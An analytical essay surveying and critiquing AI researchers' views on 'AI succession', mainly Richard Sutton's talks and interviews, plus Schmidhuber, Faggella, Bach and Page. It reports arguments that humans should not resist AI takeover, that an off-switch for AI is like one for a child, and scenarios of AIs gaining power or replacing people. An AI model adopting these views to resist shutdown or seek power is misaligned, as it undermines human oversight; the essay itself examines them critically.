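In May 2023 Sutton spoke on "AI Narratives" at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. According to fishpoint's summary, he traced the fear of AI to a habit of seeing every encounter in terms of rulers and ruled. Strong tribes have often enslaved or slaughtered weaker ones, so people expect a stronger intelligence to do the same. Sutton found the fear understandable but rejected the usual conclusion that humans must control AI so that it benefits only humans. He predicted a more interesting, abundant and dynamic world. The history he cited supports the fear at least as well as it supports his view, since weaker tribes were often right to be afraid.

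According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton said in Toronto in June that it is arrogant to presume human goals are the best ones, and that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. Moravec had taken nearly the opposite view, seeing little wrong with bondage for robots that enjoyed it. Sutton's argument works only if AIs have interests that slavery could harm. Even then, people could avoid the wrong by never building such machines. Sutton can reply that somebody will build them anyway, so the only question is how to treat them, but then his moral argument depends on that prediction.

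The Toronto talk touched on all of the milder claims. Sutton said that people will inevitably augment themselves with technology and that the freedom of "enhanced" beings is already a moral question, which points to merger. He also raised citizenship for AIs, which could lead to ceded control. He wanted people to celebrate what AIs achieve as an extension of human civilisation, which is close to the descendant framing. He cautioned against holding AIs in an inferior position and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our "successors". He may have meant that AIs will take over if people mistreat them, which would leave people a way to avoid succession, or that AIs will take over in any case and people had better be on good terms with them.

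Sixteen days later he gave a keynote, "AI Succession", for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Jacobin reported him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first phrase appears word for word in the retirement passage of Moravec's synopsis, so Sutton was almost certainly quoting Moravec, although Jacobin prints the words as Sutton's own. Quoting the forecast doesn't show that Sutton shares it, but he included it in a talk that advised people not to resist, so his advice covers a succession in which AI might replace humans.

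By saying people "should not resist," Sutton also asks more of them in the Shanghai talk than in his later talks. In the Los Angeles abstract he asks only for courage and pride, which are feelings, while not resisting is a matter of conduct. A person who campaigned for a ban on superintelligence would be going against his advice however brave and proud she felt. The Shanghai talk therefore comes close to calling acceptance a duty.

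In the same keynote, Sutton looked forward to a "more inclusive civilization", a phrase that fits poorly with a future without people. The fairest reading is that he hopes for coexistence, thinks replacement possible and would advise against resistance either way. That position is consistent, but he needs to explain why people shouldn't resist if AI does replace them. He gave Jacobin a reason when he said that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans", but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the people themselves matter.

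### Prague and the ranking of intelligences

In autumn 2024 Sutton spoke in Prague at the close of Days of AI, a two-week series of events. Krutský (2024), an AI researcher at the Czech Technical University, reports in *prg.ai meetup* that Sutton called intelligence the ultimate good and the "most powerful phenomenon in the universe", with the potential to "move stars around". He also reports that Sutton described superintelligent machines as our progeny and, in Krutský's paraphrase, a "more noble succession to inefficient humans".

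In most versions of the descendant framing, people should love AIs as parents love children. In the Prague version, the child ranks above the parent. If intelligence is the ultimate good, its quantity is what matters, and people matter only as long as they are good at supplying it. Replacing them with something more intelligent would then be an improvement. In Krutský's account, Sutton did not draw that conclusion, but the premise allows it.

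Sutton's definition of intelligence makes the premise hard to accept. In Prague, he defined it as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. An expert poisoner has that ability, and people don't admire her more as she gets better at poisoning. Krutský also asked how anyone should measure nobleness, and for whose benefit people should develop the technology. Sutton might say that more intelligent beings tend to choose better goals, and at least some of his listeners heard something like that from him. One asked whose "brain children" people were creating, since few cultures have much part in building AI. Sutton answered that more intelligent agents will be more objective than people, whatever their makers' origins.

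The listener's phrase resembles Moravec's, and Sutton has also called AIs "humanity's mind children". But Sutton's answer weakens the comparison to children. If a sufficiently intelligent machine reaches the same views whoever built it, then its views don't come from its makers, and a machine built by aliens would be just as much like us.

He also compared calls for central control of AI to restrictions on free speech, and proposed a society of many agents with many goals who help one another because all of them gain. Krutský asked whether diverse goals would lead to cooperation or to competition over scarce resources. That depends on how much each side has to offer and how easily one can take what it wants by force. People with different goals trade peacefully when each has enough to offer and force is difficult. Far more capable machines might gain little from trading with humans and might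 easily take what they want.

### One talk in several cities

Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025 and gave his first large public talk after that at Upper Bound. Amii published it as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), and he repeated parts of it in almost everything he said in public over the next nine months. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, his examples of centralised control were letters asking for a pause, efforts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power. He called the arguments for controlling AIs and for controlling people "eerily similar". He wanted decentralised cooperation instead, though he granted that humans often "suck" at it.

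The list mixes different kinds of things. A government cap on computing power is central control, but a company that trains its own model to refuse certain requests is making a decision about its own product, and an open letter has no power over anybody. He also admits that humans cooperate badly, which is a problem for him because the peaceful future he describes needs at least one party to be good at cooperating.

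He took this up in Singapore on 6 June, before nearly 600 people at the National University of Singapore and more than 4,000 online. The university had already invited Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, to speak in the same series. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" and blamed AI's dangers on people. He proposed leaving the AIs as they are and improving the world around them, arguing that beings raised where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate. He expected superintelligent agents to take several decades to build.

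This is his most reassuring talk, and it contains his best argument for coexistence. Incentives do shape behaviour, and the world would be safer if AIs gained by honest dealing than if they gained by cheating. But an environment that rewards cooperation today may not do so once one side is much stronger. Keeping the incentives right would then require rules that a very powerful AI could not escape, and whoever enforced them would be much like the central authority that Sutton warns against.

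In September he was back in Shanghai for the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology event. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports him saying that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. He also listed four tenets of realistic forecasting about AI, the last of which is that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. That is at least a forecast of ceded control, and it might surprise anyone who heard only the Singapore talk. He ended by recommending courage, pride and a sense of adventure, as he had in Edmonton and would again on 10 February 2026, when he spoke to mathematicians and scientists in Los Angeles.

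| Lecture | Nearest claim | What stays open about humans |
|---|---|---|
| Edmonton, May 2023 | None: AI makes the world better without human control | How the benefits would reach people |
| Toronto, June 2023 | Ceded control, with hints of merger and descent | Who holds power once AIs are citizens |
| Shanghai, July 2023 | Replacement as a possibility, with advice not to resist | Whether the "inclusive" civilisation has living people in it |
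| Prague, autumn 2024 | Descendant framing, with the children ranked higher | What becomes of the "inefficient" parents |
| Edmonton, 2025 | Descendant framing at most: humans build machines that design | What humans do after that |
| Singapore, June 2025 | Coexistence, with nobody in central control | Whether coexistence lasts |
| Shanghai, September 2025 | Ceded control, since power goes to the most intelligent | What the less powerful can count on |
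| Los Angeles, February 2026 | None in particular: an "inevitable next big step" | Everything, including survival |

The bluntest wording appeared before more than one kind of audience. Both Shanghai talks raised the question of power or survival at large conferences, and the Toronto talk raised it at a university event about society and technology. A change over time is easier to see. Sutton called his 2023 keynote "AI Succession" and his 2026 lecture "The future of AI", and in accounts of his later lectures he no longer tells people not to resist. He hasn't given up the idea, since he discusses succession openly with Patel. He may have learned that the word "succession" alarms people, or decided that cooperation was the better argument.

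Some of the difference between cities must come from the hosts. Sutton used the phrase "courage, pride and a sense of adventure" in Edmonton, Shanghai and Los Angeles, so he was probably giving much the same talk each time, and NUS News may have left out the tenet about power for lack of space. The clearest contrast is with his technical lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he spent the hour on how to build a superintelligent agent, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The student newspaper reports nothing about succession, although the talk was about the kind of machine that would succeed humans. The lecture fits what Sutton told his Edmonton audience in 2025, that philosophy is only a hobby and he spends his days programming.

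### Replicated and designed beings

Sutton's "inevitable next step" is part of a history of the universe that he explained most fully to Patel. In his account, dust gathered into stars, stars gave rise to planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. An engineer who designed a mind would understand it, and so could change it deliberately and much faster than natural selection could. Eventually AIs would design other AIs, and replication might disappear altogether.

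Of the four claims, Sutton's history of the universe requires only the weakest form of the descendant framing, that humans make the first designed minds. It does not require replacement. Stars still shine after planets have formed around them, and planets are still here after life began, so the pattern suggests that designed beings would be added to the world without replacing people. Merger also fits, since a person with a redesigned brain would be partly replicated and partly designed. Sutton derives ceded control from a separate premise, that power flows to the most intelligent, so someone could accept his whole account of the universe and still insist that humans should stay in charge of what they design.

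The history also can't show that the next stage is good. An asteroid impact can begin a new era in the history of life, but the animals it kills have no reason to welcome it. BetaKit reports that in 2025 Sutton described building intelligent machines that would then design things themselves as part of humans' role in the universe. "Role" makes this sound like a task that people ought to complete. But no one gave stars the task of making planets, and if the earlier steps just happened, people don't have a duty to take the next one merely because they can.

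Designing an AI also does not guarantee understanding it. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but not what it learns, and they often cannot explain it afterwards. Moravec conceded much the same in 2026. Sutton's own plans would make AIs even harder to explain. At MIT he proposed an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets itself problems, learns ways of solving them and uses the results to build its model of the world. He compared it to a baby working out what it can do with each of its toys. He thinks the core could fit in "something like five pages of code". Its makers would understand that code, but once the agent had some years of experience, they might understand it about as well as parents understand a grown child.

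Sutton could reasonably answer that he never promised more than a general understanding. In an interview with the University of Alberta, he said that science would let us understand ourselves "in outline, not in the specifics", and compared the achievement to Darwin's. Darwin understood natural selection without knowing how any particular animal worked. But a general understanding does not let anyone change a particular mind at will, which was supposed to be the advantage of design.

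Sutton's technical views also affect what the successors would inherit. Today's chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they carry something like Moravec's cultural inheritance, but Sutton thinks they are a "dead end". He told the MIT audience that he wanted a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world, and learns from experience". At first, such a machine would inherit little from humanity except its learning procedure. It could still pick up human knowledge and manners by living among people, and his Singapore remark about the world in which AIs grow up suggests that he expects this. If so, its kinship with us would depend on how much time it spent with people and what it learned from them, and a machine that first learned in a simulated factory would be our child in a much weaker sense than one that first learned among people.

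### Schmidhuber and survival by neglect

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, invented the long short-term memory network with Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. Much speech recognition and machine translation ran on it for years. In his talks he says that humans will not remain "the crown of creation". He expects AIs to spread into space, where nearly all the matter and energy is and machines don't need air. He also expects them to take little interest in us, which he compared in a 2017 Guardian interview to our interest in ants.

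Schmidhuber therefore forecasts AI succession without replacement. He expects humanity to lose its leading place because the main events of the future will happen far away, without human involvement. He also expects people to go on living on Earth because nobody will have a reason to bother them. His forecast doesn't quite fit ceded control either, because if the AIs do leave, people might run their own planet and live much as they do now, with no say over the rest of the galaxy.

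The weak point is the idea that neglect keeps people safe. Ants survive human indifference because they are small and numerous and can live in pavement cracks, but building a car park still kills the ones underneath, even though the builders bear them no ill will. Larger animals that needed the same land as people have done much worse. Humans are more like those animals, because they need a temperate planet with farmland, clean water and breathable air. They would be safe if AIs wanted nothing that Earth has. The most dangerous time would be before the AIs left, when the factories, mines and power stations for their journey would all be on Earth.

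Schmidhuber's reason for calm also conflicts with Sutton's, so a person can't consistently accept both. Sutton expects things to go well because people and AIs will deal with each other and both will gain. Schmidhuber expects the AIs to find people too dull to deal with. If so, cooperation cannot protect people, because the AIs, as the stronger party, would have nothing to gain from it. But if Sutton is right, the AIs will stay involved in human affairs, and it will matter a great deal who has more power.

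### Agüera y Arcas on extermination and symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, shared the Toronto stage with Sutton in 2023 and agreed with much of what he said. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he accepted that automation raises serious questions about whether human agency will become obsolete, and that it is hard to say who should choose the values of AI systems. He also liked Sutton's ecological descriptions of technology. But he rejected equating intelligence with dominance, which he called a patriarchal worldview. He said people who picture smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record".

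That holds if extermination means that one species sets out to kill another because it is cleverer, but it is much less convincing if extermination only means that the less clever species ends up dead. Sailors and settlers wiped out the dodo and Steller's sea cow within a few generations of finding them, by hunting them or bringing in other animals, and human intelligence had a lot to do with how they got there. Agüera y Arcas could say that these cases show carelessness and hunger, and that a wiser species would have behaved better. Many people today do try to save endangered animals. But the dodo should worry anyone who relies on Schmidhuber's indifferent machines, because people wiped it out without any hostility towards it.

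Sutton agreed with him on stage and said that his own thinking aimed to avoid dominance. By the end of the session they also agreed that technology can seem to follow an inevitable path, but that history has unforeseen downturns and that culture and individual decisions can matter. Yet in his Shanghai keynote just over two weeks later, Sutton advised people not to resist. If individual decisions can change the outcome, a decision to resist might too.

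Agüera y Arcas has since developed the ecological side of his view in his book *What Is Intelligence?* An abstract from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, for a talk on the same theme, begins with John von Neumann's idea that computation is at the heart of every living system. Researchers have seen something like life emerge from randomness in artificial-life experiments, and the results suggest that symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms join to make a new one, plays a central role in evolution. Partners in a symbiosis have to model each other. When they merge, they can compute in parallel, which makes them better at modelling others and harder for others to model. Agüera y Arcas's group has also trained several learning agents together and found that this modelling leads to more cooperation than classical game theory, which assumes selfish players, predicts. The abstract links such cooperation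 to "intelligence explosions" that neurobiologists know from evolution.

Applied to people and AIs, the theory would favour something between merger and coexistence, in which neither could easily do without the other. This would not require implants, and many people already find it hard to work without software. The theory gives a better reason for optimism than Schmidhuber's, because a partner that needs you has a motive to keep you alive. But the AI has to need people too, and one that could maintain its own power stations would need them much less than they needed it.

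The best-known case of symbiogenesis also had mixed results for the smaller partner. The mitochondria that supply energy to our cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They now exist in huge numbers in nearly every animal and plant, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside a cell. If humans lasted for a billion years on those terms, they would have survived, but with very little say in their future.

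## What scientists say when questioned

Since 2024, several interviewers have asked Sutton about succession and the fate of humanity. He gave some answers that his lectures leave out, and he sometimes changed the subject.

### Sutton on children and extinction

Sutton's bluntest remarks appeared on 4 October 2025 in a Wall Street Journal essay by the author David A. Price. Price had thought of AI researchers as either optimists, who believe they can align AI with human interests, or doomers, who want a time-out before AI exterminates everyone. He then came across a third type, who seemed untroubled by that prospect, and named them the "cheerful apocalyptics". *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's article for the website Futurism, repeats what Sutton told Price and adds commentary that goes much further than Sutton did.

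| Statement | Whose words | What it says about humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing | Sutton | Nothing directly; it is an objection to controlling AI |
| Nothing is "sacred" about humankind, and most species go extinct | One word from Sutton, the rest paraphrase | Extinction would be ordinary |
| We are "the most interesting part of the universe right now", but may not always be | Sutton | They may lose their leading place |
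| "I think it would be OK", if we were holding the universe back | Sutton | Conditional acceptance of their extinction |
| "What's the big deal, anyway?" | Price, describing the third type | Indifference |
| Top AI figures are "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe us out | Futurism's headline | A wish for extinction |

The headline is unfair to Sutton, who spoke on the record and expressed no such hope. He gave a conditional answer about extinction, and he hedged the condition with "if it was really true". He did not say that people are holding the universe back, and it is hard to see how they could be. They live on the surface of one small planet, and an AI that wanted more room could use the rest of the solar system, as Schmidhuber expects AIs to do. People might hold the universe back by refusing to let anyone build superintelligence, but a change of policy would fix that without anyone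 having to die.

The condition still shows what Sutton would count as a good enough reason. He would judge by whether the universe is "the best universe that it could" be, a standard that gives human survival no special protection. Many people would agree to move a village to make way for a reservoir if the villagers got new houses, but hardly anyone would agree to flood the valley with the villagers still in it, however badly the city needed water. Sutton's answer covers both cases. If he was imagining a population that dwindles over centuries because people have fewer children, he is close to Moravec's comfortable retirement. If he was imagining something quicker, few people would be as calm about it as he is.

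Landymore objects that people who think like this call humanity expendable while also giving it a vital role in cosmic history, as the stepping stone. The two claims are consistent, since builders need scaffolding and take it down afterwards, but the comparison is flawed because people, unlike scaffolding, care what happens to them.

Sutton's question about children is more persuasive at first. A button that turned off a child is a horrible idea because it would kill her. But by Sutton's own account digital minds are different. He told Patel that every new child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas people could copy what one digital intelligence has learned into the next. His interview with the University of Alberta raises the possibility of bringing back a person's digitised mind "twice, or 1,000 times". If engineers have saved a machine's memory and can restart it tomorrow,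 switching it off is more like sending a child to bed than killing her.

Sutton could reply that the threat itself is wrong. A woman whose employer could put her to sleep for fifty years whenever she annoyed him would not be free, even if she always woke up in perfect health. This is a good reply if AIs have interests like hers. But free adults already live under a similar threat. Police can arrest them and courts can lock them up, and most parents would want somebody to stop a grown son who was shooting at strangers. Police can also expect to overpower the son. Sutton expects the most intelligent AIs to end up with most of the power, so nobody could count on overpowering them.

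### What Patel asked and what Sutton answered

Patel had interviewed Sutton a few weeks earlier, in September 2025. They talked for a little over an hour, mostly about whether today's chatbots are the right path to intelligence, and reached succession in the last twelve minutes. Sutton began with a four-part argument that succession is inevitable. Patel accepted all four parts, so they discussed how people should feel about succession. Sutton granted that it could have bad outcomes but encouraged people to "think positively". Neither man asked outright whether biological humans would still exist.

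Sutton called kinship with AIs a choice, then wondered aloud how something people hold so strongly could be chosen. Adoption may be the best model for what he had in mind. A couple who adopt a teenager become his parents by deciding to, and he is as much theirs as any other child, though they may still not let him drive their car.

Patel had a similar worry. He said that people could reasonably be uneasy about some future generations of ordinary humans, with no AI involved. Sutton asked whether he meant that Homo sapiens may give rise to "a new group of people", as the Neanderthals gave rise to Homo sapiens.

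Sutton was guessing at Patel's meaning, not making a forecast, but the example would not reassure many people. Neanderthals were mostly not our ancestors. They and modern humans descend from an earlier population, and Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. The two groups interbred a little, so most people outside Africa carry roughly two per cent Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans mostly replaced Neanderthals and merged with them only slightly.

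The phrase "a new group of people" also changes the claim, since Sutton had started with succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans. He then offered the word "kinship", and Patel replied that the Nazis were humans too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Counting AIs as family therefore does little to reassure someone who fears that entities we don't fully understand will become very powerful very fast.

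Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, and that nation states often seem to him "out of control". He added that people's attitude to change depends on what they think of the present. He thinks the present is "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

This doesn't answer the question about the Nazis. A German shopkeeper in 1932 had almost no influence over who would govern his country, but it mattered enormously to him and his neighbours who did. Sutton's reply is stronger as a comparison between human and AI rule. Human rule produced the Nazis and could produce something worse, so anyone who wants to keep AIs out of power has to believe that humans are likely to rule better. That belief may be wrong, but Sutton gave Patel no reason to expect AIs to rule better, and a bad situation can get worse. Patel made this point with the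 example of someone living under the last tsar, who might have agreed that Russia needed change and still have wanted to know what kind before supporting it, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change.

Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but then moved from what the successors would be like to how much say anyone deserves in it. He told Patel that people should avoid a "feeling of entitlement" based on having been here first, and asked how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future.

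Sutton has a point, because being here first does not entitle anyone to run the galaxy. But when newcomers with better weapons arrive in an inhabited country, most people now think the newcomers owe the inhabitants a great deal, including the right to stay alive and to go on governing themselves. Inhabitants who insist on this are asking for much less than control of the whole future. Sutton asked about control of the future, and he did not say whether he would grant this smaller demand.

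He had made a similar argument before. In August 2024 he was a guest on Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode that Faggella's notes title "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". If that is right, people who fear ceding control to AI fear losing something humanity never had. No single body directs the species, but governments cooperated to wipe out smallpox and agreed to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By Chin and colleagues' definition, then, humanity has a fair amount of control to lose.

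Patel then said that parents would be wrong to plan for their son to be president and their daughter to run Intel, but right to give both good values, and that people could treat AIs the same way. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

Sutton's doubts about values fit badly with what he had said earlier in the interview. He had told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. In reinforcement learning the goal comes from a reward function, the rule that determines which results count as good. Sutton called this function "arbitrary", since it could reward winning for a chess program and nuts for a squirrel. The squirrel's rewards evolved, but the people who build the first successors will have to choose the machines' rewards, and so give them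 values, whether or not humanity agrees on any. Sutton suggested including a reward for understanding the environment better, which is itself a choice about values and would not obviously protect anyone living in that environment.

By the end, Sutton had moved some way towards Patel's position. He agreed with teaching children general principles, and added his condition that change should be voluntary. He then said that people have been trying to design a society for thousands of years, and that children will always have values that seem strange to their parents. Patel wanted to know how to make sure those values would not be harmful, but the interview ended without an answer.

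Just before they discussed succession, Sutton told Patel about a fear he had for AIs. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn different things and then absorbs what they have learned. He warned that you "can lose your mind this way", because the imported material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and take over the mind that absorbed it. He expects this to become a big problem, so he thinks an AI should be careful about what it lets into its mind, even from its own copies. Sutton did not say so, but a country deciding whether to let AIs run its banks and army has a similar reason to be careful, as does a person thinking of connecting her brain to an AI.

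In Singapore that June, the moderator, Bryan Low, had asked him about the view that companies should develop AI behind closed doors to keep it safe. According to NUS News, Sutton acknowledged that people's intuitions differ and then said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". No doubt some are, but he was answering a question about danger with a claim about motives, and people who want control may still be right about the danger.

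### An answer for investors

Sutton was more reassuring in a 2026 podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed discussed Oak Lab, the company they had founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, asked what would happen if everything went right. Sutton said that they would have "sort of true intelligence" and that it was hard to imagine exactly what would come next. When Lin suggested that humans would become irrelevant, Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all." He expected the world to become "even more exciting and interesting for humans".

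This comes close to promising that humans will still be around, which Sutton had not promised Price or Patel. It is also compatible with what he told Price, because the universe could become more interesting to humans while humans became a less interesting part of it. They could be excited by it and still be irrelevant to it, as an amateur astronomer is to the galaxies that thrill him. Sutton then turned to large language models, which he thought might be "at risk" from his approach.

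The setting may have affected Sutton's answer. He mentioned during the recording that he had talked with his hosts that day about investing, and most company founders would avoid discussing human extinction at such a time. Lin immediately said that he didn't believe in human irrelevance either, so he had little reason to press Sutton.

Lin's question deserved a fuller answer because of what the company is trying to build. According to Sequoia Capital, it aims to create a mind with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed said this is impossible with current technology but could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton added that people would copy a trained agent and let it keep learning, instead of training each one from scratch. A firm that could copy a skilled AI worker and run the copy on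 20 watts would have little economic reason to hire a person.

Javed also told Sequoia Capital that no single system could learn everything, because the world is too big. Two of the largest systems could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. This supports Sutton's case for decentralised cooperation, because AIs that can't fully predict one another would find it harder to cheat or dominate one another. It doesn't protect smaller minds, though, and a much larger system might predict a person quite well. Sutton said in the same interview that no simulation can show what is going on in other people's minds. If that remained true for a superintelligence, humans would have some protection, but people already manipulate one another without any such simulation.

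### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella says plainly some things that Sutton leaves open. He is a popularizer, not an AI scientist. He runs Emerj AI Research and interviews researchers, policymakers and philosophers on his podcast about "what's after man". Sutton was the second guest in a series that Faggella describes, in *Joscha Bach*, as being about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Faggella defines a worthy successor as an entity that is more capable and intelligent than humanity, better able to survive and, as a result, more morally valuable.

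Faggella's test requires a successor to deserve its position, while in Sutton's account power goes to the most intelligent whether they deserve it or not. Faggella's test therefore has the advantage of giving people a reason to reject some successors. But capability doesn't obviously bring moral value with it. Many philosophers would deny that the existence of a machine that felt nothing had any value in itself, even if the machine could outthink and outlast everyone.

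Faggella discussed this question in January 2026 with Robert Wright, who wrote *The Evolution of God*. In *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), they consider whether Faggella is a "successionist", whether it matters that an AI is sentient, and whether AI will have any use for us. They also treat succession as a range of scenarios, some of which people should avoid. Faggella can make that distinction easily, because a sentient successor might pass his test and one that isn't sentient could fail. The distinction is harder to make for someone who judges a successor by its intelligence alone.

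Scenarios also differ in whether AIs share human values and whether their interests conflict with ours. Wright and Faggella discuss both. Two brothers can love the family farm for the same reasons and still go to court over who gets it. Likewise, an AI could share every human value and still want the same land or electricity that people want. Moravec hoped that machines would share our goals and values, but shared values alone would not keep people safe.

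Faggella accepts that a worthy successor might not keep humans around, which this report calls replacement. He doesn't soften this by appealing to kinship, since he requires the successor to be valuable but not to be our child. He told Price that "the eternal locus of all moral value and volition" will not be opposable thumbs. That is probably right, but people can agree with it and still want humanity to survive.

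The test also doesn't depend on consent, because a worthy successor is one that humanity should want to take over, whether or not people actually want it to. If most people voted against such an AI taking over, Faggella could say that they were wrong about its value, but he would need a further argument to show that anyone may override their vote. De Garis at least said openly that many people would disagree and that there would be a war.

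Faggella thinks that humanity should eventually build a successor, but he wants to delay doing so because he does not trust a race between companies to produce a worthy one, since a race rewards whoever finishes first. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, he discusses whether humanity should eventually create artificial general intelligence (AGI). His map of the debate, which he presented in London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella*, separates the end state that people want from the methods they favour for getting there. He can therefore want something more radical than many AI executives do and also want to get there more slowly. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, disagree with him about method and may not share his goal.

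Landymore is wrong to place Faggella among people who want to create artificial life "at all cost", because Faggella wants to wait. Waiting would also help people who reject his goal, because it would give them time to argue. It would not protect them in the long run, since the delay ends when somebody builds an AI that passes the test.

Other guests on the podcast approach the subject differently. Faggella's *Richard Ngo* introduces a researcher who spent long periods at OpenAI and DeepMind, in an episode called "A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures". A state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, so Ngo's subject is a range of good futures rather than one ideal heir. That range could include futures with people in them.

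### Joscha Bach and the longest game

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, was the sixth guest in the series. He judges a successor by how long a game it plays. He explained to the podcaster Lex Fridman that a cancer plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, because it multiplies quickly, destroys the body and usually dies with it. In Fridman's *Joscha Bach*, he says that people should ideally build agents that play "the longest possible games", which means holding off entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down, for as long as possible "by doing interesting stuff".

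Bach's standard is better than raw intelligence. Sutton's Prague definition gives no reason to think less of a skilled poisoner, but Bach can say that someone who poisons her own community is playing a short game. His standard also gives an AI a reason to look after people if they are part of the larger system it depends on. That seems likely at first, because humans would still be mining the ore, making the chips and mending the power lines.

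Bach's example also suggests how this could fail. He told Fridman that a few cancers are infectious, such as the one that has devastated Tasmanian devils. Devils pass it on when they bite each other, so the cancer survives the death of any one host. An AI that could copy itself to other machines, and eventually off the planet, would be more like an infectious cancer than an ordinary one, and could benefit from playing a short game at our expense. Even an AI playing the longest game might decide that humans, who burn through their own planet's resources, are playing the short game, and remove us as a doctor would a tumour.

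"Interesting" is also a risky standard. Sutton told Price that humans are the most interesting part of the universe right now, and Bach wants agents that do interesting things. But what is interesting depends on who is judging, and if only AIs were left, they might find human history fascinating without wanting to continue it.

Bach is more hopeful about coexistence than this argument requires. In June 2023 he debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. According to the summary in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), Bach thought that humans and AGI could live together harmoniously if they developed a shared purpose and an incentive to align with each other. He thought that AGI might become integrated into everything, including human minds and bodies, a form of merger. He agreed with Sutton that global control of AI is unrealistic. But he was uncertain which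 future was likely, whereas Sutton calls succession inevitable. That uncertainty gives Bach a reason to keep some options open, including stopping.

Leahy made the argument personal by telling Bach "you die". The Inside View's interview *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* returns to this remark, and in it Bach also discusses caring equally about "mindchildren" and actual children. If he does care about them equally, his view differs from the one in Sutton's Prague talk, which ranked the machines above their "inefficient" parents. Equal care should also rule out replacement and any merger forced on the unwilling, since parents who love two children equally don't let one take everything the other has.

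Equal care would protect human children less if mind children greatly outnumbered them. Digital minds are easy to copy, and there could one day be a thousand mind children for every human child. If each counts for as much as a human child, and parents add up the interests of all their children, the human children will lose whenever the two groups want different things. Bach could avoid this, and do more for the human children than his equal affection would, by promising every child some things regardless of the numbers, such as a safe home and a say in how the household runs.

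## Private remarks and attempts to count

Sutton, Faggella and Bach have stated their views publicly, and anyone can check the recordings. Much of what people believe about AI scientists' private opinions comes from secondhand accounts of conversations, or from numbers that measure something other than those opinions.

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" during an argument at a party. The physicist Max Tegmark heard the argument and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's account, Page saw digital life as a natural and "desirable" new stage in the history of the cosmos. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people gave digital minds their freedom and made no attempt to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do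 so. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

Apart from "specieist" and Google's old slogan "Don't be evil", this account is nearly all Tegmark's paraphrase. He made up the label "digital utopianism" for Page's position. A careful listener's paraphrase is decent evidence of roughly what someone thinks, but poor evidence of how they qualified it. Page counts as a successionist because of the word "desirable", which may be Tegmark's.

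If digital minds were free and became much more capable than people, they would probably end up in charge, so from Tegmark's account, Page seems to have welcomed AI taking control. The account doesn't show that he welcomed AI replacing people, who could stay on Earth while digital life spread elsewhere, as Schmidhuber expects. Musk's question also implies that Page was confident nothing precious would be lost. If so, the two men were arguing at least partly about a prediction, and Page may not have thought human extinction acceptable.

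The insult settles even less. Tegmark explains it as accusing someone of treating some life forms as inferior because they are based on silicon rather than carbon. But a person can regard AIs as equals and still object to being ruled by them, just as one can with foreigners.

Retellings have changed the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider version, set at Musk's 44th birthday celebration, in which Page accuses Musk of preferring humans to future digital life forms and Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Musk, who competes with Google in AI, gets the last word in this version and has told the story himself in interviews. Page rarely speaks in public and doesn't seem to have given his side. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought that we should "let digital minds take over", a much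 stronger claim than that we should let them be free.

When Jacobin asked Yoshua Bengio about Page and Sutton, he said they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. The reporter asked what exactly he wanted to outlaw, and he named work on AIs that are designed to pursue their own interests and could become stronger than humanity. His proposal would ban a kind of engineering, not an opinion, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone has quoted Page correctly.

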